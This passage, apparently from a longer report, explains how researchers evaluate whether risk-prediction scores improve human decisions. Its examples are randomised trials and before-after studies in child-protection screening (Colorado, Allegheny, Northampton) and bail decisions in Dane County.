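The novices may have learned to make relevant judgements, such as when to dismiss a report about missing school despite its high score. Such decisions can serve the purpose of screening even if they don't improve accuracy in predicting the target outcome.

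Alternatively, the novices may have copied a habit. If the feedback in training consists of experienced workers' decisions, novices can learn that those workers usually dismiss a certain kind of report, but not why. They would then agree with experts more often, even if the habit were bad.

Both groups may also be responding to the same vivid details. A caller's graphic description of a filthy kitchen can alarm anyone, while a brief mention that an infant has lost weight may be easy to miss. Experience does not necessarily prevent this, so experts and novices could be wrong about the same families.

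Each explanation predicts something different if a researcher changes the cases:

| Change | Relevant judgement | Copied habit | Vivid details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the narrative but keep the score and records | Most departures from the model stop | Departures continue if the habit depends on something in the records, such as the child's age | Most departures stop |
| Add a striking detail that has no bearing on safety | Little change | Little change | More departures |
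| Add an undramatic detail that does bear on safety | Decisions change | Decisions change only if the habit covers that detail | Little change |

Independent specialists would have to decide in advance which details bear on safety. The researcher should randomly assign some novices to read the narratives without practice. If these novices disagree with the model on the same cases as trained novices do, reading the narratives explains why trained novices resemble experienced workers, and the practice may have added little. Testing trained novices some weeks later on unfamiliar kinds of allegation would show whether they could apply what they had learned to new cases.

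Changing the details can show what novices respond to, but not whether their decisions are good. Including referrals where the law determines the answer would partly check this. For example, a novice who dismisses the clear allegation of sexual abuse with a low score is wrong whatever the records later show. But such cases are unlikely to be the difficult ones.

For harder cases, a researcher could use old referrals and compare decisions with several outcomes, such as injuries over the following weeks, what investigators found and whether the family needed help. If novices have gained relevant judgement, their decisions should match at least some of these outcomes more closely, even if they predict removal no more accurately. Pennsylvania requires screeners to send allegations of abuse for investigation, so those referrals have an investigator's findings whatever the screener thought. Using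 them avoids the gaps in outcome data that arise when screeners dismiss referrals. But screeners mostly exercise discretion over neglect and other less serious reports, and someone who judges abuse allegations well may not judge those equally well.

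## What do studies that follow outcomes in deployed systems add?

All the measures so far score individual decisions. An organisation may simply want to know whether the people it serves are better off when its staff can see the model's prediction. To find out, a researcher can show staff the prediction for a random half of the cases and compare what later happens to the people in each half. The researcher doesn't need to know anyone's first judgement or the correct answer for any single case.

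The outcome must be recorded for everyone, whatever the staff decide, or the selective labels problem returns. It should also differ from the model's target if the decision can directly affect that target, as investigations can affect removals. Hospital admissions for injuries are a better outcome to measure than removals, because a hospital records a broken arm whether or not the county investigated the family.

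### A trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* describes such a trial, which Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers met to decide which referrals to investigate. Someone read each allegation aloud, and the team could then open a score from 1 to 20 for a random selection of families. The software showed no score for the others. Like Allegheny's model, this one predicts removal within two years, mostly from the family's past contact with child protection.

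The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Grimon and Mills randomised households, and a family stayed in the same group if somebody reported it again. In a similar trial elsewhere by Maria Fitzpatrick and others, a family could change groups with each new report, which makes long-term effects harder to measure.

Teams could choose whether to look at the score. They wrote it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of decisions where it was available, and may have looked at it in others. Grimon and Mills compare all children whose teams had access to the score with all those whose teams did not, so their results show the effect of offering it.

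The study linked the children to statewide hospital records and counted six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment. The count began 30 days after a child entered the trial, because an investigation can itself lead to a medical visit.

| Hospital visits per child | Without access | Change with access | Relative change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −0.069 | −13% | 0.11 |
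| Injuries | 0.166 | −0.034 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −0.016 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −0.034 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −0.005 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −0.002 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six outcomes were lower with access, but none of the differences is significant at the 5 per cent level. For injuries, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. Grimon and Mills also combined the six into a harm index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower with access (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not this way of combining them. Counting each relevant visit once instead gives a fall of 13 per cent (p = 0.10). The trial is therefore moderate evidence that access helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

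The estimated fall in injuries also changed, from 29 per cent in the January 2025 version of *Better Together?* to 21 per cent in the February 2026 version. Another abstract of the paper gives 29 per cent for the same number of children, so a smaller sample does not seem to explain the difference.

For 11 per cent of the children assigned to access, the team tried to open the score but the software could not show it. These children did about as well as those in the group without access, which supports the main result.

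### Better outcomes without closer agreement

Access did not change the share of children the teams investigated, which was about 30 per cent. It also did not make the teams follow the score more closely, since the investigation rate was nearly the same at low and high scores, with or without access. An earlier draft reported that teams with access were slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children, but this result came from including 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool. A researcher who measured only agreement with the model would have concluded that the score made no difference.

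Outcomes can still improve if teams investigate the same number of children but choose different ones. Suppose a county receives referrals about 100 children, half with high scores and half with low ones. Ten of the children are in danger, and an investigation would protect any of those ten.

| | Without access | With access |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring children investigated | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
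| Low-scoring children investigated | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Children in danger who are investigated | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Children who later come to harm | 7 | 4 |

If a high score counts as a recommendation to investigate, agreement with the model is 50 per cent in both columns.

Grimon and Mills find signs that something like this happened. Among children whose referrals the teams dismissed, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had access to the score, but the difference narrowly misses significance at the 5 per cent level. Among children the teams investigated, investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent when the teams had access and 6 per cent when they did not. Investigators did not normally see the score, so they are unlikely to have found more injuries because a high score made them look harder.

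Better choices could explain the whole improvement only if the investigations were quite effective. Random assignment gave both groups about the same average risk at the start, so if the dismissed children were at lower risk with access, the investigated ones must have been at higher risk, by about 0.14 standard deviations. Yet the results imply that they came to no more harm than the investigated children in the other group. By a rough calculation, investigations must then have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per child with access than without it. That is a large effect, since the harm index of children who entered foster care during the trial was only 0.46 higher than that of other children. Some of the improvement may instead have come from better use of other services, such as voluntary visits to families whose referrals the teams dismissed.

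The teams' notes offer some clues about how the score helped. Teams with access to the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits came almost entirely in complicated cases, meaning those where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion took at least 15 minutes or the child had recently been in hospital. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history, which left workers freer to consider what had changed.

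Teams that weighed the score against the current allegation in this way would be using it critically, but word counts are weak evidence of how people reasoned. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about the family's history. A future trial could test this by adding a third group of families, for whom the software shows only a reminder to check the history.

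### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, because state law settles some referrals whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest predicted risk. They use the children whose teams had no access to the score, and make assumptions that favour the model:

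| Team's decision | Decision by score alone | Outcome used in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | The recorded outcome |
| Dismiss | Dismiss | The recorded outcome |
| Investigate | Dismiss | The recorded outcome, as if the child had lost nothing by the dismissal |
| Dismiss | Investigate | The recorded outcome minus an assumed benefit from the investigation |

The paper repeats the calculation for a range of assumptions about how much an investigation reduces harm. Teams with access to the score did slightly better than the best case for the score alone, unless an investigation reduces harm by at least one standard deviation, which is implausibly large. The difference is not statistically significant, so the trial does not prove that teams with the score would outperform the score alone. But following the score alone would probably have produced worse results than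 the best case.

A county could also keep the teams and require them to investigate the referrals with the highest scores, much as Allegheny's high-risk protocol does by default. Among children who scored 20 and whose referrals the teams dismissed, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score and 0.1 above average when they could (p = 0.07 for the difference). Teams that could see the score seem to have already found most of the high-scoring children whom such a rule would protect.

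### The racial gap in Allegheny County

Grimon and Mills also found that access to the tool reduced investigations of Black children with low scores, but their sample included only 170 Black children. In Allegheny County, about half of all referrals involve a Black child. But the county introduced its tool for all screeners at once in August 2016, so it had no randomly assigned control group.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, therefore compare the periods before and after the tool was introduced. The study covers 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019 for which the county could decide whether to investigate. They measure the gap between referrals that involve at least one Black child and those that involve at least one White child but no Black child. If the gap would have stayed the same without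 the tool, any change in it is an effect of the tool.

| Gap between the two kinds of referral | Before the tool | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Investigated, for similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| A child removed within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

The gap in investigations narrowed most, by 6.0 points or 65 per cent, for scores of 18 to 20, which usually trigger the high-risk protocol. Across all scores, the gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly widened again, but the reduction lasted at high scores.

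Other changes in the county could also have narrowed the gap. To account for this in the analysis of removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues compare referrals that staff could choose whether to investigate with allegations of abuse that the county must investigate whatever the score. Between 2015 and 2019, the gap in removals fell by about 1.8 points for the discretionary referrals and by 0.1 points for the mandatory ones. The tool's estimated effect is the difference, a reduction of 1.7 points. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a reduction of 3.5 points to almost no change. The same comparison can't be used for investigations, because the county investigated the mandatory referrals both before and after the tool was introduced.

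A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions. The county could narrow it by investigating more White families without good reason, or by overlooking Black children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also count two kinds of error:

| Share of all referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, but a child was removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
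| Investigated, but no child was removed within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |

Both kinds of error became rarer for both groups, so accuracy on removals rose by about two percentage points. This is reassuring, but an investigation that helped a family stay together counts as an error by this measure. Investigations that substantiated no allegation also fell by 18 per cent for both groups, but rose among the mandatory referrals.

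The study compares Allegheny's practice before and after workers got this tool and its default decisions, and the racial gap seems to have narrowed. The study does not show whether the model would be fair without human oversight or whether screeners used the score well. A default that sends most high-scoring referrals to investigation can narrow the gap even if screeners never think about the score, because both groups' investigation rates move towards 100 per cent. The results also describe the system as the county ran it, including the period when the software fault lowered many scores.

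### Judging bail decisions when some outcomes are missing

Unlike researchers who use hospital records, those who study bail cannot avoid the selective labels problem. When a judge requires a defendant to deposit cash bail before release, nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released without it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a randomised trial can still reveal whether a recommendation changed the number of errors. They call a decision correct if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would otherwise commit an offence or miss court, and releases without a deposit someone who would not. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases with a recommendation and 1,000 without, and "offends" covers either kind of misconduct:

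| | Without recommendation | With recommendation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without a deposit, then offends | 150 | 144 | −6 |
| Released without a deposit, does not offend | 600 | 596 | −4 |
| Cash bail, would not have offended | Unknown | Unknown | +4 |
| Cash bail, would have offended | Unknown | Unknown | +6 |

Because cases are assigned randomly, each set contains about the same number of people who would not offend if released without a deposit. If the judge releases four fewer of these people without a deposit, the judge must have needlessly imposed cash bail on four more. The recommendation therefore prevented six errors and caused four, a net reduction of two, even though nobody knows the total number of errors in either group.

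This reasoning assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if a judge told a defendant about a high risk score and the warning changed the defendant's behaviour. It also assumes that a recommendation in one case does not affect decisions in others. To make this second assumption more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues use only first arrests.

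Comparing the judge with the AI alone is harder. Suppose the judge releases 20 people without a deposit where the AI recommends cash bail, and four of them offend. The AI would have made 16 errors on these cases, and the judge made four. The judge also requires cash bail from ten people whom the AI would have released without a deposit, and we don't know how many of them would have offended if released that way. Overall, the AI would have made at least two more errors than the judge (if none of the ten would have offended) and at most 22 more (if all ten would have).

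Ben-Michael and colleagues apply these methods to interim data from their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a simple scoring system based on age and criminal history. The assessment produces scores for the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed rule combines these into a recommendation for cash bail or release without a deposit. The data cover 1,891 cases:

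| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision agrees with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge requires cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the error rate for any of the three risks. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, access to the score did not make teams follow it more closely, but children seem to have done better. In both places, the change in agreement was a poor indicator of whether access helped.

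The recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, and following them automatically would have led to more needless cash bail. For new violent crime, the total error rate would also have been significantly higher. Whether the judge or the recommendations do better depends on how bad each type of error is considered to be. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone without a deposit. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. The data do not clearly favour the recommendations alone at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

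The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide the same cases from the same information. It too would have required much more needless cash bail. This is weak evidence about newer models, or about a system given more than a short list of facts.

The data cover only about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled in the trial, and Grimon and Mills note that an earlier analysis of the trial evaluated only one judge. The definition of a correct decision is also incomplete, because requiring cash bail counts as correct even when the person would commit a crime with or without it.

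### What an average effect leaves out

A randomised trial can show that access to a model helped on average without showing which decisions it improved. Suppose that, in every 1,000 children, access to a score prevents injuries to eight and leads to injuries to three others because the score wrongly reassured the team. The trial will record five fewer injuries per 1,000 children, the same result as if access had prevented five injuries and caused none. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same child under the other condition, so the trial cannot identify the three bad decisions.

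Trials are also a poor way to assess individual workers. The Colorado trial included about 170 workers and 4,681 children, so even if each worker had decided alone, there would have been only about 28 children per worker. The estimated effect on injuries was imprecise even with all the children included.

Results from one county may not apply to another. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors used a risk score to help decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. In Colorado, access did not lead to more investigations or services for high-scoring children, and Grimon and Mills found no clear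 change in later reports. The score informed different decisions in the two trials. Grimon and Mills also think their results may depend on teams having discussed each case together and known what the model left out.

The choice of outcome can matter as much. In Colorado, later reports from the police fell by 12.5 per cent with access to the score and those from school staff rose by 7.6 per cent, though either change could be due to chance. Only about 2 per cent of the children were removed from home, so the trial had roughly a one in five chance of detecting a 15 per cent change in removals. If Grimon and Mills had used removals, the model's own target, as their outcome, they would probably have missed a real benefit of that size. Hospital records do not show the distress that a needless investigation can cause. The number of investigations stayed the same in Colorado, but if access to a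 score increased it in another county, researchers who looked only at hospital visits would miss any added distress.
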